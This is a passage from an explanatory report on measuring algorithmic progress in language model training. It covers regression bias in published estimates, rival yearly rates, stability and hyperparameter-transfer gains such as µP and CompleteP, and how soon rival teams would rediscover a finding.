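An analyst sees only the compute, the year and the resulting loss. Within each year, laboratory A has ten times laboratory B's compute, but its loss reflects 20 times B's effective compute. The regression attributes the whole difference to compute, so it overestimates the scaling exponent by a factor of log 20/log 10, or 1.3. From the first year to the second, each laboratory's effective compute grows eightfold, but with the inflated exponent this looks like only 8^(1/1.3), or 4.9, times more compute. The laboratories did use four times more, so the analyst attributes a factor of only 4.9/4, or about 1.24, to better methods, when the true factor is 2.

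If the laboratory with better methods instead uses a tenth of the other's compute, ten times the compute appears to help only as much as five times should. The exponent then comes out too low rather than too high, and the same calculation gives progress of 4.9× a year.

Whitfill finds both patterns plausible. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, but a company with better methods can win with a smaller model and has less reason to scale up. He ran a simulation with the real dataset sizes and dates, and set true progress at 45 percent a year. The regression estimate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between better methods and more data was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

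*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability varies by up to 61× between developers, while improvements shared by all developers amounted to 7.5×. It finds that developers' own techniques matter more for getting a given capability into smaller, cheaper models than for leading at the frontier. That fits Whitfill's second pattern, in which the regression overstates progress.

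### How large is the bias?

Whitfill tentatively estimates that Ho and colleagues overstate progress by about a factor of nine. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly constant b divided by the exponent for data, so a smaller exponent gives a faster rate. Ho and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.04, while controlled experiments give about 0.37.

The factor of nine divides the logarithm of the yearly gain, which turns 2.8× a year into 1.12× and a total of 22,000× into about 3×. Gundlach and colleagues describe it as reducing estimated progress by about an order of magnitude, which could be misread as dividing the gains themselves by nine, giving 0.3× a year or a total of 2,400×. The full correction is probably too large, because a total of about 3× is less than the 7.9× that they measured between an LSTM and a modern Transformer at a very small scale.

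Much of the gap between 0.37 and 0.04 may come from measuring different things rather than from selection. The experiments measure how fast the data term alone shrinks. The formula Ho and colleagues prefer has no irreducible loss, so their exponent describes the percentage fall in the whole loss, most of which more data can't remove. We can compare the two with the corrected Chinchilla formula from the earlier worked case. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, it gives a loss of 2.17, of which only 0.20 depends on the amount of data. One percent more data lowers the whole loss by 0.033 percent, close to what Ho and colleagues found. For a model with 100 million parameters and a billion tokens, the figure is 0.11 percent, less than three times their 0.04.

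Ho and colleagues tested a version with an irreducible loss and got similar exponents. But that version put the irreducible loss for their main test text at about zero, which is implausible, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of a realistic value. They think their exponent differs from the experimental one because of the range of model sizes in their data. Whitfill also acknowledges that the exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection.

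Whitfill's objection still stands. The bias affects nearly every estimate that uses records of published models, and its direction is still unknown. To address it, he suggests assigning methods or compute at random in experiments, or finding something that changed developers' compute without changing their methods.

### Newer estimates and what they measure

The estimates published since 2024 range from 1.6× to 60× a year, partly because they measure different things.

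*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and benchmarks on a single scale, which makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the paper's main method gives 6× a year, with a range from 2× to 50× across families of models. A simple regression on the same scale gives 20×, and direct comparisons of models centre on 10×.

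MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates progress of 16× to 60× per year for models from 2023 to 2025. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The post fits a line through the models that reached a given capability with the least training compute at the time, so it measures catch-up, or how quickly others can match an ability that some model already has. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers can train on a stronger model's outputs and copy methods that others have shown to work.

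Few models lie on each of these lines, so one pair can distort the result. Epoch AI points out in its newsletter that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times. A critic commenting on the same LessWrong post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, considers 16× to 26× a reasonable, though maybe slightly high, estimate of how fast the compute needed for a given benchmark score is falling. They think this range overestimates real catch-up, in part because developers of later models are more likely to train for the benchmarks.

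Anson Ho, who wrote the newsletter post, estimates progress at 10× a year across all training, including the work after pretraining, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. He is also the first author of both *Algorithmic progress in language models* and the Rosetta Stone paper, so the three figures aren't independent opinions. He doubts his own estimate because 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3's training about a million times more efficient than that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although the two designs don't look that different. He more readily accepts a comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. They used about the same training compute, and the newer model's higher score on a broad exam-style test implies progress of 2× to 5× a year.

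Estimates from 2026 are mostly lower. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach uses the nanoGPT speedrun to estimate 1.6× a year for a small model with fixed data, or about 2.2× if better data is included. Patel and Han's joint rate for recipes and text was also about 1.6×. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools published rates and takes 1.9× as the low end of its range. It also cites a study which found that the price of running open models at a fixed test score fell about 3× a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. That rate depends strongly on the chosen score.

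| Source | What needs less compute each year | Gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining to a fixed loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8× (1.5–64×) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training to a fixed level on combined benchmarks | 6× (2–50×) |
| MIRI | Matching existing capabilities, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |
| Anson Ho's judgement | All training, including after pretraining | 10× (2–50×) |
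| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | A small model at a fixed loss | 1.6×, or 2.2× with better data |
| Patel and Han | Small models at a fixed test score | 1.6× |

The low figures come from small models under controlled conditions, and the high ones come from large models, benchmark scores and training that includes far more than a better recipe. We should expect this pattern if some gains grow with compute. A finding that lowers pretraining loss is best compared with the 2.8× figure. Compared with MIRI's figure, it would look like a tiny part of progress, mainly because that figure includes many other kinds of improvement.

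### Adding up the parts

Ho and colleagues extended their trend and got a gain of 22,000× for language models up to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reach the same total by multiplying the gains from individual components. They measured a gain of 7.9×, at a very small scale, from all the changes between the LSTM and the modern Transformer. Multiplying this by published estimates of 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better tokenizers gives 75.8×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

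Scale-dependence closes most of that gap, since extending the scaling lines to the 2023 frontier gave their earlier total of 3,360×.

| Total | Gain | Left to explain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trend in published models | 22,000× | |
| Components at small scale | 75.8× | 290× |
| Components extended to the 2023 frontier | 3,360× | 6.5× |

None of these totals was observed at the frontier. Ho and colleagues call the 22,000× a naive extrapolation and say that no pair of models in their dataset shows a gain of even 10,000×. With a halving time of 22 months, the slow end of their revised interval, the gain over nine years would be about 30×. The 3,360× ranges from 485× to 35,860× if the gap between the exponents changes by a quarter in either direction. So the remaining 6.5× is well within the uncertainty of both totals.

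The periods don't quite match either. Gundlach and colleagues compare totals for 2012 to 2023, but the 22,000× covers 2014 to 2023. Starting the same trend in 2012 would give about 200,000× and leave a factor of about 60 unexplained.

Every component in the 3,360× dates from the Transformer's arrival in 2017 or later. A trend of 2.8× a year gives only about 500× over those six years, so the components' total is about 6.5 times what the trend predicts. The trend also implies large gains before 2017, but the list includes none from that period. The totals may therefore agree partly because an excess after 2017 makes up for missing progress before it. Ho and colleagues did find clearly faster progress after the start of 2017 than before, but splitting the data at other years made little difference, and they don't regard this as strong evidence of a speed-up.

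### What could explain the remainder

Data and tokenizers are the simplest candidates for explaining the gap. Gundlach and colleagues included them in the small-scale total but left them out of the 3,360× because the published estimates are so uncertain. Multiplying 3,360× by 3× for data and 1.68× for tokenizers gives about 17,000×, which leaves only 1.3× unexplained. This probably overcorrects, since they treat 3× as an upper limit for data and the gains may overlap.

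Longer passages could also contribute, because a model that can look back over more text predicts the next word better, even with the same parameters and training data. Ho and colleagues roughly calculated that longer passages may have lowered the loss each year by 10 to 60 percent as much as all algorithmic progress did. If longer passages account for 19 percent of the logarithm of the 22,000×, they explain the whole 6.5×. The ablation models of Gundlach and colleagues processed only 128 tokens at a time, so their experiments would have missed most of this effect. However, part of the gain isn't a saving, because attention over longer passages takes extra operations that the 6ND rule leaves out.

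Changes in how researchers test models may have inflated the trend. Around the time of the first GPT models, developers switched from splitting text into whole words to splitting it into pieces of words. In one LSTM, the switch lowered perplexity by 30 percent, about as much as three years of progress, with no change in the architecture. Ho and colleagues checked for this by adding vocabulary size to their formula, and the halving time hardly changed.

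Innovations that nobody tested probably explain part of the 6.5×. Gundlach's comparison with the speedrun gives a rough idea of how much. The changes in the component study together give 2.85× for 2019 to 2023, while the speedrun's average rate implies 6.77× for the same years. If missing innovations account for the whole 2.4× difference, they explain nearly half of the 6.5× on a logarithmic scale. But the speedrun's average includes findings such as Muon, which nobody had before 2024. Gundlach also suspects that some of the speedrun's methods don't work on larger models, though he still thinks the component study likely missed some innovations.

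Secret methods would produce the same kind of gap. If a company publishes a model's size and test results but keeps its best technique secret, the model still raises the measured trend, and nobody outside can run an ablation on the technique. Secret methods could account for some of the 61× difference between developers, but that difference also includes poor choices by the weaker developers, and it compares developers with one another instead of measuring progress over time. Secrecy is also a weaker explanation for a gap in a dataset drawn from research papers than for one in recent commercial models, whose developers publish much less. Distillation is an unlikely explanation here, because Ho and colleagues excluded models trained that way.

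Finally, the estimated trend may be slightly too fast, because of Whitfill's bias or for another reason. The 22,000× corresponds to a halving time of about 7.5 months. If the true halving time were about 9.2 months, the trend for 2014 to 2023 would match the 3,360× without any missing innovations.

The record is too imprecise to confirm that a finding is worth 1.2× instead of 1.1×, but it can show that a list of claimed gains is too large in total. Progress of 2.8× a year is equivalent to about six independent findings of 1.2×, or one of 2× and two of 1.2×. If a laboratory credits the field's pretraining papers from a single year with a combined gain of 100×, many of those gains must overlap, disappear in larger models or come from weak baselines, unless that year was extraordinary.

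## Pricing findings that prevent failed runs or replace trial and error

An ablation usually compares runs that finished and used tuned settings. A finding that makes runs fail less often, or makes good settings easier to find, can therefore score close to 1× and still save a developer a lot of compute. RMSNorm gained only 1.09× in the earlier ablations, and the choice of learning-rate schedule gained less than 1.05×. Gundlach and colleagues say both make training noticeably more stable and reliable, but they don't estimate how much compute this saves.

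The two researchers who compared recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 found a 3.7× gain for recipes. They similarly think that work on recipes mattered less for saving compute than for making larger amounts of it usable. As models and runs grow, gradients are more likely to explode or vanish, and memory is more likely to run out.

To price such findings, a developer has to count everything it spends to get the finished model, including failed attempts and trial runs.

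### The expected cost of failed runs

Training runs sometimes diverge, which means that the loss shoots up and doesn't recover. Suppose 20 percent of attempts fail, each of them halfway through, and the team starts again from the beginning. For every success there are on average 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, failed attempts, and each wastes half a run. The expected cost is 1.125 runs, so a fix that prevents all the failures is worth 1.125×. If a share p of attempts fail and each one wastes a fraction f of a run, then

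$$\text{expected cost} = 1 + \frac{f\,p}{1-p}.$$

| Share of attempts that fail | Value of a complete fix if a failure wastes half a run | Value if it wastes 2 percent of a run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.03× | 1.001× |
| 20% | 1.125× | 1.005× |
| 50% | 1.5× | 1.02× |
| 80% | 3× | 1.08× |

The last column is often more realistic, because developers regularly save checkpoints, copies of the model's state from which they can resume. But resuming may not be enough if the same settings make the run diverge again. Suppose the team lowers the learning rate to prevent this, and the final loss ends up 0.01 nats higher. In a large model, a gap of that size can be worth about 1.3× in compute, far more than the lost work. If a fix adds 3 percent to the operations in every run, its value also falls, from 1.125× to 1.09×.

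Published failure counts are scarce. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) report some in *Tensor Programs V*, from a search for good settings for a version of GPT-3. Of 467 small runs, 101 diverged, including 18 percent of those on 4 billion tokens and 32 percent of those on 16 billion. If every 4 billion tokens carried the same risk, about 55 percent of the longer runs would have failed, so most failures probably came from bad settings rather than accumulated bad luck. They drew learning rates at random from a range spanning a factor of 1,000, so the failure rate for carefully prepared large runs could be very different.

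Some findings improve efficiency less as models grow but still help keep training stable. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested gated attention, which uses a gate to scale the attention layer's output. The performance gain shrank as training compute increased, but the gate still removed spikes in the size of the network's internal signals. A spike is only a warning sign, so estimating how much compute this saves would require knowing how often a spike ruins a run.

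### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Tuning a large model directly takes many runs, each using a lot of computing power. Tuning a small copy and reusing its settings takes much less, but the best learning rate usually changes with model size. In one test by Yang and colleagues, the best rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten as the width of a simple network (the number of values in each layer) grew from 256 to 8,192.

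With the usual starting weights, even one update can make the output of a very wide network far too large, because the output sums changes across the whole width. A lower learning rate prevents this but slows learning in the embedding layer, whose updates don't grow with width. Maximal-update parametrization, or µP, scales the starting weights and learning rates differently for different layers. With the Adam optimizer, doubling the width halves the learning rate of the hidden layers and leaves that of the embeddings unchanged. As the network gets wider, the best base learning rate then stays about the same.

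Suppose a developer uses 25 percent as much compute on tuning as on the final run, and a transfer rule cuts this to 5 percent. Total compute falls from 1.25 to 1.05 times that of the final run, a gain of about 1.19×. Without better settings, even eliminating tuning would gain only 1.25×. If the rule also found settings that improved the final run by 1.1×, the total gain would be 1.1 × 1.19, or 1.31×.

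Yang and colleagues used µP to tune a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters by tuning a smaller version with 40 million. They trained 350 copies of the smaller model on 4 billion tokens each and 117 on 16 billion each. The final run used 300 billion tokens. If compute is estimated as parameters times tokens, the search took 6.5 percent as much compute as the final run, which they round to 7 percent. This figure excludes the compute lost when their first attempt at the full-size model kept diverging, a problem they solved by storing numbers more precisely.

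How much compute the search saved depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. Running five full-size trials and keeping the best model would have taken the compute of 5 runs instead of 1.07, or 4.7 times as much. But few developers would do this. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes grid search on large models as often prohibitively expensive. For a developer who would otherwise have used published settings without tuning, the search takes 7 percent more compute, so it is worthwhile only if it produces a better final model.

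The final model performed about as well as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, which suggests a gain of up to 1.9× if both trained on the same number of tokens. But it also used a newer position encoding and higher numerical precision than the model it was meant to be compared with, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from the settings.

A smaller test on translation is easier to interpret because both approaches had the same tuning budget. Yang and colleagues could try 5 settings on a 40-million-parameter model or 64 on a copy a quarter as wide. They repeated each search 25 times. The median score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 35.33 for the small-model search and 35.00 for direct tuning. At the 25th percentile, the small-model search scored 35.27 and direct tuning scored 33.62. The best searches of each kind were almost equal, so the main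 benefit was a lower risk of poor settings.

### Gains in the final run

µP was designed for changes in width, and it works less well when a model gets deeper. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, addressed this with CompleteP. Each block of a Transformer adds its output to a running total, and CompleteP scales that output down in proportion to the number of layers. It also adjusts the learning rates and other settings to match.

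The researchers tuned the base settings on a two-layer model, then trained models with 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. The best shape they found had 32 layers, and at that depth CompleteP needed 11.8 percent fewer operations than µP to reach the same loss, a gain of 1.13×. At 179 layers it needed 34.4 percent fewer, a gain of 1.52×. The 1.13× figure is the better guide for most developers, who have little reason to choose a model as deep and narrow as the 179-layer one. Both figures rely on a scaling curve fitted to only three points.

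These gains are in the final run. Dey and colleagues say CompleteP also reduces tuning, but they didn't measure that saving. They attribute µP's growing disadvantage in deep models to settings that no longer fit, so a developer who retuned µP at full depth would presumably recover some of the 1.13×. An estimate can compare CompleteP with µP without retuning, or with retuned µP plus the compute used for retuning. Adding the full tuning saving to the loss penalty of µP without retuning would count part of the benefit twice.

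Dey and colleagues found that settings carry over reliably only when the blocks' outputs shrink in proportion to depth. But in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) found that shrinking the outputs in proportion to the square root of depth also works.

The researchers also tuned settings separately for 13 types of component instead of sharing one set across the whole model. In a model with 50 million parameters, the shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match the separate ones. When the researchers used both sets in runs with about 600 times as much compute, the gain fell to 1.32×. One trial at the small size uses about 1/600 of the compute of the large run, so roughly 190 extra trials would cancel the gain if the developer used the settings only once. Reusing them for several large models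 would spread the tuning compute across those runs.

The hypersphere study from 2026 reports a larger gain. It combines a version of Muon that keeps the size of each weight matrix constant with rules for adjusting the learning rate to width, depth and the amount of text. With 16 times as much text, the best learning rate falls by a factor of about 2.4. The study tuned one base learning rate on a model with 208 million parameters and used it for runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations. At that budget, the new recipe gained 1.58× over a strong Muon baseline with its own scaling rules. This figure includes the benefit of the modified optimizer, so the transfer rules alone may be worth much less.

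Few comparisons count the computing power used to tune the new method. *μpscaling small models* (2026) does so for a method that starts a large model from the weights of a trained small one. Tuning took 2.0 × 10¹⁹ of the 2.6 × 10¹⁹ total operations. With tuning counted, the gain over training from scratch was still about 1.4×, and leaving it out would have raised the figure to about 5.6×. Tuning should take a smaller share of the total for larger models.

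### When a prediction changes the decision

A scaling law saves compute only if it leads to a better decision. Suppose a developer is choosing between two recipes, and the worse one needs 1.5 times as much compute to reach the target. Without a forecast from the scaling law, the developer picks the worse recipe 30 percent of the time, so the expected compute is 1.15 runs. If the forecast cuts the error rate to 10 percent and takes 2 percent of a run to produce, the expected compute falls to 1.07 runs. The forecast is therefore worth 1.15/1.07, or about 1.07×. If the developer would have chosen the right recipe anyway, the forecast wastes 2 percent of a run, however accurate it is.

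A forecast can also help a developer cancel a run that would fail. If one in ten large runs would miss its target, a developer who could identify it in advance would save about 0.11 runs for every successful one. A wrong forecast can waste much more compute than that. For example, the 2020 allocation rule probably contributed to Megatron-Turing NLG being trained with 2.9 times as much compute as it needed.

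*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) tests predictions of good settings rather than of loss. The researchers fitted curves to the best settings in small runs and used them to choose settings for a run 16 times larger than their tuning budget. These settings significantly outperformed those from simpler rules, especially the common practice of keeping settings fixed. The benefit would be smaller for a developer who already has a good transfer rule.

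Such predictions can fail badly in later stages of training. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) studies preference tuning, in which developers train a model on comparisons between answers. The paper scores each choice of settings by its regret, or how far it falls short of the best one. The settings chosen using a 1.7-billion-parameter model had the maximum regret at 4 billion parameters. Settings chosen from partial runs of the 4-billion-parameter model had zero regret. Pretraining may be more predictable, but a short test at full size takes little compute and can protect against the same mistake.

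### Targets the old method cannot reach

All these calculations work only if the old method can eventually reach the target. If 95 percent of attempts fail halfway, the formula for failed runs gives an expected compute use of 10.5 full runs. If every attempt fails, no amount of compute is enough, and the compute-equivalent gain is undefined. It is also undefined if the old method levels off short of the target.

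Before calling a gain undefined, an analyst should check whether the old method would work with different settings. When Yang and colleagues copied settings from the small translation model to the larger one without µP, training diverged, so µP's gain over that procedure is undefined. But the ordinary large model trained well after they tuned it directly, so µP's gain over direct tuning is finite.

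If no amount of compute would let the old method reach the target, the analyst can still report a lower bound. Suppose the new method reaches the target and the old one falls short even with ten times the compute. If more compute never makes the old method worse, the gain at that target is more than 10×. The analyst can also report an ordinary gain at the lowest loss that both methods reach. Beyond the best result the old method can achieve, effective compute relative to that method is undefined, so a forecaster can't multiply the gain there by other gains.

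### Long passages

The value of methods for handling long passages is especially hard to estimate in computing power. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes explains that the original Transformer could in principle process passages of any length, but its memory demands would leave the chips almost idle. When a model generates text, it normally stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token. For a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, at two bytes per number, this takes about 52 gigabytes for a passage of 100,000 tokens. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, makes the parallel parts of each attention layer, called heads, share one set of keys and values. With 32 heads, this would reduce the 52 gigabytes to 1.6.

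At the same passage length, multi-query attention performs worse than the original, so an ablation on short passages could put its value below 1×. Later designs recovered most of the lost quality while keeping memory use low. These designs may bring no gain on questions about a single paragraph. On questions about a whole book, a model that can read only a few pages may fail no matter how much compute it was trained with, so the gain is undefined. An average over both kinds of question depends mostly on how many of each the test contains.

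Byrnes thinks these methods are very important but found no source that quantifies them. He doubts they could be worth more than 100×, a figure he considers while trying to make sense of Amodei's estimates. The ablations by Gundlach and colleagues used passages too short to settle the question.

The compute value of YaRN, a method that adapts a model trained mostly on short passages to longer ones, should be easier to estimate. YaRN reduces the extra training needed on long passages. If that training normally takes 5 percent of the total compute budget and YaRN cuts it tenfold, the overall gain is about 1.05×. For the attention designs, a useful experiment would measure the compute needed to reach a given loss on the last tokens of long documents, using the same chips and memory for both methods, and report a separate gain for each passage length.

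### What developers would have to disclose

Outsiders can't check most estimates of expected compute, because only the developers know how often their large runs fail. The same stability fix could be worth 1.001× or 1.5× in compute, depending on the failure rate and the work lost. Anyone who publishes such a figure without failure data should give a range and state the failure rates they assumed.

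Developers could narrow that range without revealing their methods. For each large model, they could publish the compute used for tuning and failed attempts as a share of the final run. If tuning, failed attempts and the final run together used 1.3 times the compute of the final run alone, then eliminating all tuning and failures could save at most 1.3× on that model, apart from any improvement in the final run. Developers should separate failures by cause, since a normalization method doesn't prevent hardware failures. They should also say whether their utilization figures already include the time lost to failures, so that readers don't count it twice.

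These figures still wouldn't show the value of an older fix, because developers no longer train large models without it. To measure it, they would have to train models of several sizes with the old recipe and publish how often the runs fail. Reliably telling a failure rate of 20 percent from one of 5 percent takes about 75 runs of each recipe, which is practical only for fairly small models.

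## From a multiplier to how much sooner capabilities arrive

A training change can have a multiplier of 1.2× that holds up against a well-tuned baseline at several scales and still do little to bring capabilities forward. Another team might have found it three months later, few large developers may adopt it, or a better method may replace it within a year. To work out how much sooner capabilities arrive, an analyst also has to estimate how long the finding gives an advantage and how much compute goes into runs that use it.

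### Converting a gain into months

If better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed capability by a factor r each year, they cut it by rᵗ in t years. A finding with gain g therefore equals t years of progress when rᵗ = g, which gives

$$\text{months of progress} = 12\times\frac{\log(\text{gain})}{\log(\text{yearly rate})}.$$

The right yearly rate depends on the question.

| Question | Yearly rate | A 1.2× gain equals | A 2× gain equals |
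| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How does the finding compare with usual progress in recipes alone? | 1.24× | 10 months | 39 months |
| How much sooner can a developer with a fixed budget reach a given pretraining loss? | 3× | 2 months | 8 months |
| How much sooner can that developer reach a given capability, counting progress after pretraining? | 10× | 1 month | 4 months |
| How much sooner does the frontier get there, if budgets also grow? | about 12.6× | 0.9 months | 3 months |
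| How much sooner can later developers match an existing capability? | 16–60× | 0.5–0.8 months | 2–3 months |

The 1.24× yearly gain comes from the small-scale experiments that paired recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, a 1.2× change equals about ten months of progress in recipe design. It brings capabilities forward by less than that, because text, post-training and budgets improve at the same time.

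Effective compute grows 12.6× a year if frontier budgets grow 4.2× a year and methods improve 3× a year. A forecaster who uses only the 3× gets the time saved by a developer with a fixed budget, which is more than twice the time saved at the frontier.

The last row uses MIRI's estimates of catch-up, which are a poor guide to when a new capability will first appear. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes that effective compute doesn't distinguish between reaching existing capabilities with less compute and reaching new ones.

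### A simple counterfactual account

A finding speeds up the field only until someone else would have found it, or found something that replaces it. A rough measure of its contribution is

$$\text{contribution} = \log(\text{gain})\times T\times s,$$

where T is the number of months until that date and s is the share of frontier compute used in runs that adopt the finding.

In this example, a new optimizer has a gain between 1.1× and 1.4×, the range for Muon at about a billion parameters. The other inputs are guesses.

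| | Low case | High case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain | 1.1× | 1.4× |
| Months until someone else finds it | 4 | 24 |
| Share of frontier compute that adopts it | 20% | 80% |
| Contribution, with natural logarithms | 0.076 | 6.5 |
| Same contribution as a 2× gain for the whole frontier lasting | 3 days | 9 months |

The high case is 85 times the low one. The logarithm of the gain accounts for a factor of 3.5, adoption for 4 and the date of rediscovery for 6. Running more experiments to measure the gain more precisely would therefore leave most of the uncertainty.

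With effective compute growing 12.6× a year, a developer that adopts the optimizer reaches a given capability about two weeks sooner in the low case and seven weeks sooner in the high case, a smaller effect than the last row may suggest. This applies to capabilities that arrive before the rediscovery, while those that arrive well after it come at the same time either way.

The time saved also can't exceed T, the time until another team would have made the same finding. By the conversion formula, a 10× finding equals 25 months of progress at 3× a year. But if another team would have made it after four months, it can bring a capability forward by at most four months.

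Slow adoption doesn't necessarily reduce the contribution. If developers take six months to adopt a method no matter who publishes it, the advantage starts and ends later by the same amount. The contribution does shrink if a better method would have replaced this one. For example, if a better optimizer, developed independently of this one, would have arrived after 10 months, the high case falls from 6.5 to 2.7.

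The share s is an average over the field. The date when any developer first reaches a capability depends more on whether the leading developer adopts the finding than on this average.

### When a finding changes later research

The advantage can outlast the rediscovery if other findings build on the first one. A comment on the discussion thread *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* gives an extreme case in which important discoveries have to come in a fixed order, one a year. Making the 2025 discovery in 2024 would then bring every later one forward by a year.

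Research on training is less sequential. If 5 percent of later progress depends on a finding, and the finding came 12 months early, the field stays about 0.6 months ahead for as long as that line of research continues. A finding that reduces the compute needed for training also reduces the compute needed for experiments, so researchers can try more ideas. This extra effect is hard to measure, and an estimate should list it separately instead of increasing T to account for it.

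### How soon would someone else have found it?

Research on science in general suggests that, for most findings, it would take a long time for someone else to make the same discovery. *How common is independent discovery?*, an article in the newsletter New Things Under the Sun, reviews several studies. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 percent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but the answers imply a risk of only about 2.5 percent per project. In structural biology, where a central database records almost every protein structure, more than one team was independently working on the same or a closely related protein in 2.9 percent of cases.

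If the chance that someone else makes a discovery is 2–3 percent a year, the chance that nobody makes it within 20 years is 54–67 percent. An even chance of rediscovery within four months, the figure in the low case, would require a yearly chance of 88 percent. An even chance within 24 months would require a yearly chance of 29 percent.

Important ideas attract more competitors. In the structural biology data, the most studied group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. New Things Under the Sun gives an example in which an important idea has a 10 percent chance of being discovered each year, which leaves a 12 percent chance that nobody finds it in 20 years. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are most at risk of going undiscovered, because few people look for them.

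People know in advance that a way to train language models with less compute would be valuable, so the rate of rediscovery for such findings is probably well above 10 percent a year. The rediscovery doesn't have to be exact, since a different optimizer that fixes the same weakness ends the first one's advantage just as well.

The rule for dividing compute between model size and data is a useful test. Kaplan and colleagues published a version in January 2020, and the Chinchilla paper corrected it in March 2022. The correction was worth about 2× in compute to the largest developers, and they all had a reason to look for it. It still took 26 months, which is close to the high case. Another developer may have noticed the error earlier and not published it.

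Explaining the error took another 27 months. Two teams published part of the same explanation in June 2024. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) describe Pearce and Song's work as concurrent and independent. Both teams found the counting error in the older rule, although Pearce and Song used about a thousandth of the compute.

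If either team had dropped the project, the shared part of the explanation would still have appeared that same month. But publishing it in 2022 would have made it available about two years sooner. An earlier result can make an idea easy to find, so simultaneous discoveries don't show that it was always easy. Here, Pearce and Song relied on data that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered from the Chinchilla paper only two months before.

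### How much compute past findings took

Many more people could make a finding that takes a day on one chip than one that takes a year on a cluster. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute went into 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used. For each one, he calculated the total operations used to train all the models in the original paper's experiments. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips.

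Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations. Most of these are ways to run the same calculations faster or on more chips, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. The operations used for the other 27 grew 2.53× a year (95 percent interval 1.86× to 3.38×). Chip speed per dollar grew only about 1.3× a year, so cheaper hardware alone doesn't explain the growth.

The amount of computation used in the experiments behind a finding varies widely. The Transformer's experiments took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, and those for the Chinchilla rule took 1.05 × 10²³. The second figure must leave out the Chinchilla model, because training that model alone took more. On one H100 chip at 40 percent utilization, the Transformer's experiments would take a little over a day and the Chinchilla experiments about eight years.

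Barnett then asked which innovations would still have been possible under a limit on compute. A limit equal to GPT-2's training compute, or to the speed of eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of them. He concluded that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His table also supports a less optimistic view of how much progress is possible with little compute. A limit of 10²¹ operations would have allowed 18 of the 36 innovations, but nine of those took negligible compute, and most of those nine save time rather than operations. Only nine of the other 27 fit within the limit, and none of the eight innovations from 2024 does.

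Researchers sometimes use more compute than they need. Porian and colleagues closely reproduced the Chinchilla rule with a search for good settings that took 2.04 × 10²⁰ operations, followed by one set of runs that took 1.54 × 10²⁰. The total is about a three-hundredth of the figure for the original experiments. From these small runs they predicted the best model size for Chinchilla's budget to within 15 percent. Knowing what answer to expect must have helped them, but the original team might still have found the rule with far less compute.

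Barnett acknowledges that his totals omit failed experiments, the earlier research that each innovation built on, and much of the later testing at scale. The survey also excludes post-training and the methods of closed developers. It counts innovations without weighting them, so RMSNorm, worth 1.09× in the earlier ablations, counts as much as the Transformer. "Half of the innovations" therefore can't be read as half of the progress until someone estimates the compute-equivalent gain of each innovation, which Barnett suggests as future work.

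If the trend in his data continues to 2028, the median innovation that takes more than negligible compute will need 10²⁴ operations. Fewer groups will then be able to rediscover a typical finding, so T could grow even as the number of researchers increases.

### Does withholding a finding delay it?

Forethought argues that keeping a finding secret to avoid speeding up AI progress achieves little if the method's gain grows with scale. As training budgets rise, the new method's advantage grows until even a crude version beats a carefully tuned baseline. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, a badly built one might still need 100 times less compute than an LSTM, and a good one 1,000 times less. Larger budgets also make methods worthwhile that nobody would have noticed at smaller scales.

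Experiments by Sanderson and colleagues provide some support. The methods they had classified as needing a lot of compute did worse than the baseline in the smallest models, but matched it as models grew. A group that could test only the smallest models would have rejected these methods.

The Chinchilla rule shows the limits of this argument. Its gain also grows with scale, but a large advantage is obvious only to people who run the comparison, and nobody published the correction until Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of many sizes with the same amount of compute. The Transformer is also evidence against the argument, since its inventors needed only one machine with eight chips to see that it was better.

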